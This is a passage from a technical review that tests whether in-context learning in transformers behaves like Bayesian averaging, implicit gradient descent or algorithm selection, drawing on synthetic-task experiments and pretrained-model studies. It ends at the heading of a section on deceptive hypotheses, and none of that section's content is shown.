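Each column of the table describes a narrow version of an account, and broader versions can fit some results that would count against the narrow one. This is easiest for the Bayesian account if its prior is left open. A network that predicts 0.40 after four observations with mean 0.5 does not match a mixture over +1 and −1, but it exactly matches a mixture over a normal prior. A network that reaches 3 when w = 3 may likewise have a wider prior than its training data suggest. Sensitivity to order can be explained by hypotheses in which order carries information, which are reasonable for language. The tests therefore count against the Bayesian account only if researchers fix the hypotheses and their prior weights in advance, usually to match the training data.

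A failure on prompts unlike the training data may not be evidence against the theory of why training should produce a mixture. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) points out that the theory's results concern what training should produce "at the population level", meaning with unlimited data from the training distribution.

The tie test cannot rule out algorithm selection if the network may blend its procedures, as the validation method of Bai and colleagues can. If the blending weights can be chosen freely, Bayesian averaging is a special case of selection. No test can rule out algorithm selection if one of the learned procedures may itself be a Bayesian average. To be testable, the account has to specify the procedures and the score used to choose among them.

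Implicit gradient descent can come close to the Bayesian prediction under the skewed prior if it starts from the prior mean of 0.8 instead of zero. With a penalty on moving away from that mean, set by the prior's variance, it predicts 0.46, compared with the Bayesian 0.54. This version still fails under the discrete prior, because its predictions rise without limit as the observations grow. But if the account allows any loss and any adjustable quantity, it includes mirror descent on the hypotheses' weights, which gives the Bayesian answer in every row. No test of outputs can distinguish that version from Bayesian averaging, so the evidence would have to come from how the network's activations change from layer to layer.

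## Experiments on transformers trained for artificial tasks

Artificial tasks make the Bayesian account testable because researchers choose the prior and can therefore calculate the exact Bayesian predictions before they look at the network's.

### Memorizing and generalizing predictors

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear regression with a limited number of tasks. They drew M values of w from a normal distribution before training, and every training prompt used one of these values with fresh inputs and noise. This design distinguishes two Bayesian predictors that would be identical if every prompt had a new w. The memorizing predictor's prior covers only the M training tasks, while the generalizing predictor's prior is the full normal distribution.

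The memorizing predictor estimates w as a weighted average of the training tasks w₁ to w_M:

ŵ = Σ vᵢ wᵢ, with vᵢ ∝ exp(−Σ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

The sum in the exponent runs over the examples in the prompt, so vᵢ is the posterior weight of training task i. The generalizing predictor is ridge regression. The earlier prompt had the pairs (1, 1.8) and (2, 3.9), the new input 3 and a noise variance of 1. If the only training tasks were w = 1 and w = −1, the memorizing predictor would put nearly all its weight on w = 1 and predict 3.00. Ridge regression predicts 4.80. With more examples generated with w = 2, the ridge regression prediction would approach 6, while the memorizing predictor would still predict 3.

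In the main experiment, w had eight coefficients, prompts held up to 16 examples, and an eight-layer transformer was trained on 128 million prompts. With up to about 64 training tasks, the network's error closely followed the memorizing predictor's, so it was accurate on those tasks and poor on new ones. With more training tasks, its behaviour moved towards ridge regression, and it did much better than the memorizing predictor on new tasks but had a higher training loss.

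To locate the change, Raventós and colleagues kept M fixed and trained on more prompts. Below a task-diversity threshold, which lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, further training brought the network closer to the memorizing predictor. Above the threshold, it brought the network closer to ridge regression, even though the network had already been trained on each task thousands of times. The threshold was the same with larger batches and longer training.

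Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network was still memorizing but could not store so many tasks precisely. They replaced each task in the memorizing predictor's prior with a small normal distribution around it, using the width that worked best on new tasks, and the transformer still did better. The training tasks did not fill up the space of possible tasks either. The number needed to do that grows exponentially with the number of coefficients, but the threshold grew only in proportion to it, from about 2¹⁴ for eight coefficients to 2¹⁶ for 32.

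### In what sense the network is non-Bayesian

Raventós and colleagues call the network's behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian because it departs from the best predictor for the training data. But the network approximates ridge regression there, which is also Bayesian under a normal prior. The network therefore behaves like a Bayesian predictor on both sides of the threshold, but above it the prior differs from the distribution of tasks in the training data.

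The loss-minimizer argument cannot explain this result. A predictor with a lower training loss existed, and additional training took the network further from it.

The transformer's match with the memorizing predictor at low task diversity also rules out gradient descent on the squared error of a linear model, started from zero. That method's predictions grow in proportion to the y values in the prompt, while those of the memorizing predictor level off. Above the threshold, this test can't distinguish gradient descent from ridge regression, because ridge regression's predictions are also proportional to the y values.

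When Raventós and colleagues drew the tasks from a Laplace distribution instead of a normal one, which has a lower peak and lighter tails, the network again learned the best predictor for the full distribution, which in this case isn't ridge regression. Transformers therefore don't default to ridge regression when they have too many tasks to memorize.

### Generalization that later disappears

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, followed a 12-layer transformer through training on the same regression problem. With 128 to 2,048 training tasks, its error on new tasks first fell to the level of ridge regression and then rose, a pattern researchers call transient generalization. By the end, its predictions lay between those of the two predictors. With 4,096 tasks or more, the network kept its ability to solve new tasks throughout training.

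Wurgaft and colleagues looked for the same pattern in three families of task:

- **Balls and urns.** Each task is an urn with its own proportions of several types of ball, and the network predicts the next ball drawn. The memorizing predictor averages over the urns used in training. The generalizing predictor counts the balls of each type so far and adds one to each count.
- **Linear regression.** The set-up follows that of Raventós and colleagues.
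- **Classification.** The prompt lists noisy items with their labels, then repeats one of the items with different noise, and the network must give its label.

To place a network between the two predictors, they defined a relative distance:

relative distance = ½ × [1 + (d(h, G) − d(h, M)) / d(G, M)]

Here h is the network, G the generalizing predictor and M the memorizing predictor, and d measures how far apart two sets of predictions are. The result is 0 for a network that matches G and 1 for one that matches M. A network equally far from both gets 0.5 whether that distance is small or large, so Wurgaft and colleagues also report the absolute distances. In all three families, networks trained on more tasks were closer to G. With an intermediate number of tasks, networks started out close to G and moved towards M as training continued.

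They then wrote the network's prediction after a context c as a blend of the two:

prediction = v × M(c) + (1 − v) × G(c), with v = 1 / (1 + e^(−η))

η = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average training loss is than the other predictor's. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the two predictors, each measured as the size of a compressed file containing the predictor's code and data. The memorizing predictor stores every task, so its file grows with the number of tasks. At first the complexity penalty dominates and v is small. The term with N grows during training and eventually favours the memorizing predictor.

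The formula's only free parameters are α, β and γ. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them to the outputs of networks from 11 training runs, without access to the networks' weights. The formula accounted for 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions in regression. Its agreement with the networks was 0.92 in classification, and the rank correlation was 0.97 for balls and urns. Wider networks memorized more, and their fitted β was smaller, meaning a smaller penalty on complexity.

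Training fixes v in this formula, and the prompt changes only the weights inside each predictor, such as the memorizing predictor's weights on individual urns. A Bayesian mixture of M and G would also use the prompt to update v. If v were one half and M's total log loss on a prompt were 5 higher than G's, Bayes' rule would reduce v to 0.007.

Fixed weights would also weaken the mixture guarantee. With v fixed at one half, the blend's log loss can be up to 0.69 higher than the better predictor's at every step, or 69 over 100 predictions. If Bayes' rule updates v, the excess is at most 0.69 in total. But Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula only to prompts from training tasks, so we can't infer from the good fit whether a prompt from a new task would shift a network's weight towards the generalizing predictor.

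They also dispute one of Raventós and colleagues' findings. In the balls-and-urns task, networks trained on many urns still moved slowly towards the memorizing predictor. On this view, crossing the threshold mainly makes memorization take longer. Under the formula, however, the time can become infinite when the two predictors' training losses are nearly equal, so the two groups may disagree only about a range of task diversity where the change is too slow to observe.

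### Weights that the prompt sets

Experiments with several families of function test whether a network updates its weights within a prompt. Panwar and colleagues trained a transformer on two families of linear function with ten coefficients and no noise. The first coefficient was always 3 in one family and always −3 in the other, and the remaining nine came from a standard normal distribution. The exact predictor is

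prediction = β₁ × prediction for family 1 + β₂ × prediction for family 2

where β₁ and β₂ are the posterior weights of the families.

Suppose the first example has x₁ = 0.5 and y = 2, and the squares of the other nine inputs add up to 9. The posterior weight of the first family is then 0.66, so averaging estimates the first coefficient as 0.96, while hard selection estimates it as 3. Panwar and colleagues recovered the coefficients implied by the transformer's predictions and found them almost identical to those of the exact mixture at every prompt length. This rules out hard selection as a description of the network's outputs, even on short prompts, where the two methods differ most.

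They conclude that the network does not have to recognize the task before solving it, whereas Bai and colleagues' account of algorithm selection suggests that it does. The formula does combine recognition and solution in one expression, but a network could compute β₁ and β₂ in its early layers, use them in later ones, and produce the same outputs.

Panwar and colleagues also tested whether in-context learning favours simple functions. They trained a transformer on ten families of sums of waves, where family n contained frequencies 1 to n, so frequency 1 occurred in all ten families and frequency 10 in only one. On short prompts, the network favoured low frequencies. This preference disappeared when they trained on a single family with all the frequencies, and it reversed when high frequencies were more common in training. A prior learned from the training data can explain these results, but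 a fixed preference for smooth functions cannot.

The involution test in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* ruled out hard selection and also compared the transformer's uncertainty, measured by the entropy of its predictions, with that of the exact Bayesian predictor. The two differed by 0.011 bits on average. The difference was 0.009 bits when the symbols had no fixed meaning and changed roles from prompt to prompt.

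In a second comparison, the maps either swapped symbols in pairs or moved them in cycles of three. Neither class contains the other, so the network couldn't succeed by preferring a special case until the evidence contradicted it. Its implied weights were within about 0.001 of the exact ones, although its entropy error rose to 0.077 bits. This match is weaker evidence for averaging than the first comparison, because learning where the map sends an earlier output immediately identifies the class, and after that averaging and hard selection agree.

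### Evidence that networks fail to use

The same paper's experiments with rotations show that a network can miss the Bayesian answer even on its training distribution. When the symbols were ordinary numbers, a transformer with 2.8 million parameters had an entropy error of 0.12 bits, and one with 152 million parameters had an error of 0.005 bits. When the order of the symbols changed and the network had to read it from a key, the error was 1.28 bits, and it was still 1.17 bits with 316 million parameters.

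Several controls narrow down the cause. With one fixed relabeling the error was 0.009 bits, so relabeling alone did no harm. A network trained only to read the key did so with 100% accuracy, but one that had to read the key and then perform the addition reached only 18.6%, compared with 6.25% for guessing. Replacing the key with a wrong one made no difference in the network trained on the full task, so that network had never learned to use the key.

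The networks failed on more complicated arithmetic even when the symbols were ordinary numbers. They recognized multiplication by a constant, with an error of 0.03 bits, but not maps of the form ax + b (modulo 17), where the error was 1.11 bits. A network with about nine times as many parameters did no better. The paper doesn't prove that transformers cannot learn this rule, and nobody tried the gradual training schedule that had helped with rotations. The failures still count against any general claim that a large enough transformer, trained long enough on data from a known prior, will match the Bayesian predictor.

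The paper also includes a rough test of five commercial language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all now superseded. Their uncertainty generally fell as the evidence accumulated, but their entropy errors were between 0.55 and 1.07 bits. The comparison isn't fair, because the researchers had only the five highest probabilities from some models and 20 sampled answers per question from others. They also told the models that the function was one-to-one without mentioning involutions, while the exact calculation gave involutions a prior weight of one half. A model that gave involutions a much lower prior weight could follow Bayes' rule exactly and still have large entropy errors.

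### Predictions made before the test

Feder and Urbanke used the exact Bayesian predictor to calculate how a network should respond to conditions absent from its training. Every training sequence came from a newly drawn source, so the network had no finite set of tasks to memorize and could learn only what all the sources had in common.

The largest models matched the exact predictor to within 0.01 bits per token even when much of this common structure was hidden. In one task, each of 16 labels stood for a pair of symbols, and each symbol in the pair followed its own Markov chain. The assignment of labels to pairs changed with every sequence. After 1,024 tokens, the exact predictor's loss was 0.038 bits higher than that of a predictor given the source, and the loss of eight-layer transformers was 0.040 bits higher. The loss of two-layer transformers was 0.134 to 0.143 bits higher, slightly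 worse than that of a Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairs.

The four tests of advance predictions used other sources:

| Test | Quantity, in bits | Exact predictor | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled labels | Extra loss after 1,024 tokens | 2.299 | 2.309 |
| Source changes after 256 tokens | Extra loss at token 1,024 when both chains change | 0.345 | 0.350 |
| Current token is new | Largest difference in the benefit of other tokens' transitions | – | 0.015 |
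| Copying what followed a token before | Benefit after 64 tokens | 0.262 | 0.263 |

The first test is especially useful for telling the accounts apart. In training, each label had always stood for the same pair. A method that fitted an unrestricted Markov chain to the prompt would eventually learn the scrambled source. The exact predictor can't, because all its hypotheses treat the two halves of each pair as independent, so its extra loss is predicted to level off at 2.237 bits. The transformer's loss was close to this limit, so its hypotheses seem to have been restricted in the same way.

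In the second test, the exact predictor keeps counting observations from before the change as evidence, and the transformer's loss jumped and recovered in the same way. A method that gave more weight to recent tokens would have recovered differently. The number in the table is weaker evidence, because it tests a prediction that changing both chains adds twice as much loss as changing one, and Feder and Urbanke point out that any predictor that treats the two chains separately and alike would show this doubling.

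The third test used sources in which some tokens were more common than others, whichever token came before. In such sources, the transitions already seen help predict what will follow a token that has just appeared for the first time. Transformers trained on these sources used this information, while those trained on sources without this property predicted almost uniformly after a new token, as the exact predictor does.

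### Functions of an unfamiliar kind

In Feder and Urbanke's first test, the network was confined to the family it had trained on. Raventós and colleagues' networks had gone beyond their training tasks, but the new regression tasks came from the same family, so the two results are compatible. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, tested functions of other kinds. They name all three accounts and a fourth, in which the network retrieves similar examples from the prompt.

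In one experiment, researchers trained separate transformers on linear functions, quadratic functions and small neural networks, all with 20 inputs, and tested each transformer on all three kinds. Given enough examples, a transformer did about as well as a model of the kind it was trained on, fitted to the prompt by gradient descent. For instance, a transformer trained on linear functions treated a quadratic function much as a fitted linear model would. Its error had a peak at 20 examples, which is also the number of coefficients and the point where a least-squares fit becomes unstable.

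Wang and colleagues conclude that in-context learning selects a function class from training and then optimizes within it by gradient descent. They have good evidence that it is restricted to a class. Their evidence for gradient descent is weaker because they compared errors, and any method that finds the same least-squares fit has the same errors and the same peak.

The optimization account has one advantage on these prompts. If the hypotheses are linear functions without noise, more than 20 examples from a quadratic function contradict all of them. Every hypothesis then has probability zero, so Bayes' rule gives no prediction, but an optimizer still finds the linear function that fits best. A Bayesian predictor could do the same by assuming a little noise, but the training data gives no reason to assume any.

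Wang and colleagues also trained one transformer on all three kinds of function and tested it on four new kinds, including cubic functions. On each new kind, its error was close to that of whichever single-class transformer did best. They describe this as algorithm selection and support it with a theorem on mixtures of linear tasks. The theorem shows that, under mild conditions, if one group of training tasks predicts the examples better than another, posterior weight shifts towards that group. Because the theorem assumes that the network is an exact Bayesian predictor, this selection is ordinary Bayesian updating.

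Training on more varied tasks of the familiar kinds did not help with unfamiliar ones. Panwar and colleagues had more success with new families of functions, but these closely resembled the old ones. Each function combined ten terms from a list of 55, and each term was a product of two inputs. As the number of combinations used in training grew, up to 5,000, the network came to do almost as well on new combinations as on familiar ones. It was trained on only a tiny fraction of the roughly 29 billion possible combinations, but it had plenty of opportunity to learn that every function used terms from the same list.

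### Two circuits for the same kind of task

All these comparisons use outputs. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, also traced the computation inside. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K Markov chains with ten states each, and found four phases:

| | Uses how often each state occurs | Uses how often one state follows another |
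|---|---|---|
| **Generalizing** | Predicts states in proportion to their frequency so far | Predicts the states that have followed the current one |
| **Memorizing** | Identifies the training chain from state frequencies | Identifies the training chain from transitions |

The network always began training with the generalizing strategy based on state frequencies. It then started to memorize if there were fewer than about 94 chains, and otherwise switched abruptly to the generalizing strategy based on transitions. If K was not too large, it later memorized the chains after all, another case of transient generalization. The time before this happened grew so steeply with K that Gibson and colleagues estimate a second threshold at about 7,000 chains, above which the network would never memorize. In their fitted curve, this time is 25 times as long for 6,300 chains as for 3,500. Because the second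 threshold is partly an extrapolation, it does not settle the dispute between Wurgaft and Raventós.

The two strategies based on transitions use different circuits. The generalizing one is an induction head, which finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what came next. The memorizing one, which Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head, works in three stages:

1. The first layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ).
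2. Attention in the second layer averages these vectors over the sequence, which gives a task vector φ = (1/n) Σ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ).
3. The last feed-forward step combines φ with the current state to predict the next one.

To test this description, they took the task vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the network processed a sequence from another. The network then predicted according to the first chain's transition probabilities. A linear readout of the task vector recovered the posterior over chains better than it recovered the raw transition counts. Together, these results are more direct evidence for the strong reading of the Bayesian account than any match between outputs, because the insertion experiment shows that later layers use the vector.

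The experiment doesn't distinguish averaging from hard selection, because both predict the same result. After a long sequence, one chain holds nearly all the posterior weight, so exchanging task vectors replaces near-certainty about one chain with near-certainty about another. Separating the two explanations would require setting the vector to represent, say, 70% belief in one chain and 30% in another, and checking whether the predictions mix in that proportion. Like the selective induction head, the formula for φ averages the evidence instead of summing it, which departs from Bayes' rule unless the network gets the sequence's length from elsewhere.

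Gibson and colleagues also found that the first threshold depends on which circuit forms faster. When they slowed the growth of the induction head without changing what the network could compute, the threshold roughly doubled. Near 94 chains, some networks developed an induction head and others didn't, even though they differed only in their random starting weights. A formula that depends only on the number of tasks and the amount of training, like that of Wurgaft and colleagues, can't predict which networks will develop one.

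Even a perfect match between a transformer's predictions and those of one predictor would not identify the circuit. Gibson and colleagues showed in a simplified model that, for some choices of architecture, the design of the task recognition head can also carry out the generalizing strategy. An induction head, which looks up earlier transitions, could therefore give the same predictions on every sequence as a task recognition head, which compresses them into a single vector. Feder and Urbanke note that agreement in loss, however close, does not establish that a network computes a posterior.

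## Experiments on pretrained language models

Nobody knows the prior of a model trained on internet text, so nobody can calculate the exact Bayesian predictions for it. Experimenters therefore test for properties that every Bayesian predictor, or every gradient learner, must have. If the model fails such a test, that can refute the explanation, but passing supports it only weakly, because other methods may share the property.

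Most of the models tested are small or old. Several of the tests need exact next-token probabilities, which companies often don't release for their best models. The lack of these probabilities also limited the rough test of commercial models in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*.

### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2024) compared two ways of teaching a task to Meta's 2023 model LLaMA-7B. The first was to put up to eight labelled examples in the prompt, and the second was to fine-tune the model's weights on the same examples and then test it without them in the prompt. The four tasks included sorting news stories by topic and judging whether film reviews were positive.

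The order of the examples makes no difference to ordinary gradient descent. Shen and colleagues arranged eight news examples in ten orders and found that the output probabilities varied much more with prompting than with fine-tuning. This held even when the fine-tuning method processed a few examples at a time and so depended somewhat on order.

The two ways of learning also changed the output distribution differently. Shen and colleagues found that the ten most probable next tokens after prompting overlapped less with those after fine-tuning than with those after a prompt that contained the same examples in a different order. Fine-tuning also needed far more data. With eight examples, its accuracy was 36% to 49%, depending on the task. It needed 512 examples to reach 65% to 75%, which Shen and colleagues describe as comparable to prompting with only a few examples.

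The usual reply is that the network may simulate a different optimizer from the one used for the comparison. Fine-tuning changes the network's own weights, but the layers might instead be improving a small internal model, and nobody knows that model's form, starting point or loss. Shen and colleagues got similar results when they fine-tuned part of a single attention layer, but they acknowledge that they could not search all the possible sub-models.

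One of their own controls supports this reply. When they fine-tuned LLaMA with different learning rates and for different lengths of time, most pairs of the resulting models shared few of their top ten tokens. Since two runs of gradient descent often differ by this measure, a mismatch between fine-tuning and prompting is weak evidence against the network running some other version of gradient descent.

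Their argument about sparsity is also weak. At LLaMA's size, the attention layer that von Oswald and colleagues built by hand would have key and query matrices that are more than 99.99% zeros, and LLaMA's own matrices have far fewer zeros. But rotating the coordinates of the activations would fill the hand-built matrices with non-zero numbers without changing what the layer computes.

The order test is harder to dismiss, because it counts against gradient descent on the summed loss of any small model. But it doesn't rule out gradient descent on one example at a time, and it counts equally against a mixture over hypotheses that treat the examples as independent.

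### Exchangeability and the martingale property

A predictor is exchangeable if it gives a sequence of observations the same probability in every order. Under the earlier rule for a coin of unknown bias, heads has probability (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2). Two sequences with two heads and one tail therefore have the probabilities

P(heads, heads, tails) = 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12

P(heads, tails, heads) = 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12

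Every mixture over coins with fixed biases is exchangeable, whatever its prior. By de Finetti's theorem, the converse also holds for infinite sequences.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the martingale property, a consequence of exchangeability. If a predictor generates further observations and adds them to its context, its prediction should stay the same on average, because its own output contains no new information about the coin.

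After one head, for example, the predictor above gives heads a probability of 2/3. If it generates the next toss, it will produce heads with probability 2/3, which raises its prediction to 3/4, or tails with probability 1/3, which lowers its prediction to 1/2. Its average prediction is therefore 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, as the martingale property requires.

Falck and colleagues tested whether GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, all released between 2020 and 2023, behave like Bayesian predictors. In one experiment they gave the models 50 coin tosses and let them generate more. Over 25 generated tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, though GPT-4 often did not. Violations were more frequent over 100 generated tosses. With numbers drawn from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4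 both failed when the data were sentences about patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

The unknown prior can't explain the coin results. Falck and colleagues calculated that adding the equivalent of ten tosses, all landing on the same side, to the reference prior would barely move the expected range. But occasional lapses could explain the failures on long runs. If a model has a 1% chance of a lapse at each toss, it has a 22% chance of at least one within 25 tosses and a 63% chance within 100. Falck and colleagues therefore put more weight on short runs and removed outliers.

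Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. The results count against a mixture over coins with fixed biases, but not against every mixture. A language model may also give weight to hypotheses in which order matters, such as that a person is making up the tosses and avoiding long runs. A Bayesian predictor with such hypotheses would also violate the martingale property. However, this reply again depends on leaving the prior unspecified.

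In *From Drift to Coherence* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues object that these tasks are artificial and that sampled text gives only an indirect view of a model's probabilities. They used multiple-choice questions so they could read the exact probability of each answer, and asked Llama-3.1-8B (2024) and OLMo-3-7B (2025) to answer the same question repeatedly.

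In a detailed example with Llama, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with five answers that the model had given independently removed most of the drift. It also raised accuracy on a set of common-sense questions from 50% to 78%, which matched the model's accuracy when it answered only once. The instruction to keep answering therefore seems to have disturbed the model's predictions at first.

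This makes the violations look less serious, but it is not good evidence of Bayesian inference, because a model that had begun to copy its earlier answers would also stabilize. Kim and colleagues note that stable average probabilities are necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property.

### Forgetting old evidence

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, proposed a specific rule for how language models depart from exact Bayesian updating. They showed models 100 tosses, of which the first 50 came from a coin that lands heads 75% of the time and the rest from one that lands heads 25% of the time. They then fitted a Bayesian filter with exponential forgetting to the probability of heads after each toss. The filter keeps a count a for heads and a count b for tails, and predicts heads with probability a/(a + b). After each toss it updates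 them as follows:

a ← γa + 1 if the toss was heads, and γa otherwise

b ← γb + 1 if the toss was tails, and γb otherwise

If the discount factor γ is 1, this is exact Bayesian updating for a fixed coin. If γ is below 1, each toss loses influence with every later toss, and the total weight of the evidence cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) tosses. The table gives the fitted values of γ, with this limit in brackets. Instruction-tuned models have had further training to follow users' requests.

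| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 (8.4 tosses) | 0.47 (1.9 tosses) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 (3.2 tosses) | 0.91 (11.2 tosses) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 (2.0 tosses) | 0.31 (1.4 tosses) |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 (8.2 tosses) | – |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 (1.5 tosses) | – |

These models date from 2023 and 2024. Even for the base version of Llama, a toss made ten tosses ago counts only 28% as much as the latest one, though Gupta and colleagues call the discount slight. They also attribute most of the departures from Bayesian behaviour to poor priors, because every model favoured heads before it saw any tosses. Poor priors can't be the whole explanation, since a discount factor below 1 changes the update itself.

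In *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (December 2025), Zhang, Yang and Wang extended the finding to rolls of a loaded die and draws from a normal distribution. They tested both versions of the Llama, Mistral and Gemma models in the table. Their filter raises each posterior weight to the power γ before every update, which departs from the weights that the mixture guarantee assumes. The best-fitting γ was below 1 in every case.

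In both papers the source changed halfway through the sequence, and forgetting is sensible when a source can change. A Bayesian predictor whose hypotheses include a changing coin would also give less weight to old tosses. Zhang, Yang and Wang compared the forgetting filter with one that never forgets, but not with a Bayesian predictor that allows for occasional changes. Such a predictor would keep using old evidence while the data looked stable and discard it after a sudden change, whereas the filter discounts old evidence at a constant rate.

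A filter that forgets would pass the martingale test. If it currently predicts heads with probability p = a/(a + b), its next prediction will on average be

(γa + p) / (γ(a + b) + 1) = p

But the filter is not exchangeable. With γ = 0.5 and both counts starting at 1, it gives heads a probability of 0.44 after heads, heads, tails, but 0.81 after tails, heads, heads. The exact Bayesian prediction is 0.6 in both cases. So a language model could pass every martingale test and still be forgetting old evidence.

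Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, argue that sensitivity to order should be measured as extra log loss compared with a Bayesian predictor, not treated as a refutation of the Bayesian explanation. This extra loss equals the sum of the KL divergences between the two sets of predictions. In the example above, the filter's prediction adds 0.05 after the first sequence and 0.12 after the second. Chlon and colleagues trace the models' sensitivity to how transformers encode each token's position.

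They also found that the models' predictions were closer to Bayesian predictions than to those of the single best-fitting hypothesis, especially when there were few observations. After one head, the best-fitting coin always lands heads, while the Bayesian probability of another head is 2/3. The finding is evidence against one kind of hard selection, though many cautious methods would also avoid predicting heads with certainty. Measuring how much worse a model's predictions are than Bayesian ones is more informative than asking whether the model is Bayesian, but a model that does much worse still isn't Bayesian.

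Forgetting doesn't explain every departure. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave coin tosses one at a time, in a conversation, to seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, which date from 2024. The smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger models' often moved too far towards 0 or 100%. Exponential forgetting makes predictions more erratic, but for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, they would still average about 75% in the long run.

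Part of the problem was the format, since some of the smaller models behaved visibly differently when all the tosses came in a single prompt. The wording may also have contributed, because Samanta and colleagues asked the models to predict the next flip. If the coin favours heads, "heads" is always the best guess, so a model trained to give good answers might put nearly all its probability on that answer without expecting every flip to land heads.

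### Averaging or one concept at a time

Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, looked for signs of hard selection in GPT-3.5 models from 2022 and 2023. They gave the models sequences that repeated a pattern of heads and tails, such as heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails. With little context, the models continued with seemingly random tosses, but with more context, one of them switched sharply to repeating the pattern. When asked whether a sequence was random, GPT-3.5 also changed abruptly from being confident that it was to being confident that it wasn't.

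Bigelow and colleagues interpret these changes as evidence that the model uses one concept at a time, because they expect averaging to produce gradual change. But averaging can also produce rapid change. Suppose the "repeating pattern" hypothesis has a prior weight of 1 in 1,000 and the "fair coin" hypothesis has the rest. Each toss that fits the pattern has probability 1 under the first hypothesis and 1/2 under the second, so it doubles the odds in favour of the pattern:

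| Tosses that fit the pattern | Weight of the pattern under averaging | Under hard selection |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 15 | 0.97 | 1 |

Both curves are S-shaped when plotted over several dozen tosses. Telling them apart would mean comparing the slope of the model's curve with the doubling that Bayes' rule predicts.

The question about randomness is an even weaker test, because a Bayesian who averages when predicting the next toss should still switch from "random" to "not random" once the weight of the pattern passes one half. The next-token probabilities are better evidence, but the results were mixed. For longer patterns, the predictions of the older model, text-davinci-003, changed more smoothly and never came close to certainty. OpenAI has since withdrawn this model, so nobody can repeat the test on it.

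### Stated probabilities and next-token predictions

Some of the evidence against Bayesian inference comes from asking models for probabilities. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested more recent models this way in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, published in October. In one task, they described eight fictional classes of protein and gave the model a prior, the results of some experiments, and two sets of likelihoods: how likely each class was to have various hidden attributes, and how likely each result was given those attributes. The model had to combine all this into a posterior. In another task, models played Twenty Questions, and the researchers checked whether each model's final beliefs matched its own judgments about each answer.

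All five models in the main tests violated Bayes' rule when they answered without written reasoning. The models were Qwen-2.5-32B and Phi-4, from 2024, and Qwen-3.6-35B and two Gemma 4 models, from 2026. By the end of both tasks, they gave the correct answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian agent did.

Reasoning greatly improved the three newer models. On the protein task their posteriors were nearly exact, and in Twenty Questions the larger Gemma 4 model stayed mostly consistent over up to ten answers. On a harder protein task with no exact formula, Gemini-2.5-Pro (2025) failed with reasoning alone but came close to the right posterior once it could write and run Python code.

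These successes don't show that in-context learning is Bayesian, because the models worked through Bayes' rule in text or code. A student can solve the same problem on paper without having Bayesian intuitions. The failures are equally indirect evidence about in-context learning, because stating a posterior from given numbers mostly tests arithmetic. A perfect Bayesian predictor of human text would also reproduce the mistakes people make when they state probabilities.

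The probabilities a model states also depend on how the researcher asks for them. Filbry and colleagues asked models about related future events and checked whether the answers contradicted one another, for example by giving a set of exclusive outcomes a total probability above 1. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, the models contradicted themselves in more than half of the scenarios for nearly every combination of model and probability rule. When they asked the questions in a single conversation, Gemini-2.5-Pro contradicted itself in 10% of scenarios and the larger Gemma 4 model in one of 30.

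A model can also work out information internally that its answers don't use. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, studied versions of Gemma-2 9B, a 2024 model, that recommend flights after observing a traveller's earlier choices. One version, fine-tuned on the traveller's true choices, agreed with an exact Bayesian assistant 69% of the time. The researchers used probes to read this version's beliefs about the traveller's preferences from its activations, and found that the beliefs contained more information than its recommendations used.

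This defense does not work for the model before fine-tuning. Its recommendations were close to chance, and even a probe trained to read the best choice from its activations agreed with the Bayesian assistant only 37% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Fine-tuning on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations raised the model's own agreement to 84%. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore show that a language model can learn to behave much more like a Bayesian on this task, but not that it had already learned to do so from ordinary training.

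The defense is also weaker for sampled text than for stated probabilities. At the standard setting, a model draws each token from its next-token probabilities, so a large enough sample reveals the same distribution. Gupta and colleagues nevertheless found sampling "often unreliable" and read the probabilities directly, as Zhang, Yang and Wang also did. The fitted discount factors therefore describe next-token inference, so a difference between what a model states and what it predicts cannot explain them.

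## What a Bayesian mixture guarantees against a deceptive hypothesis

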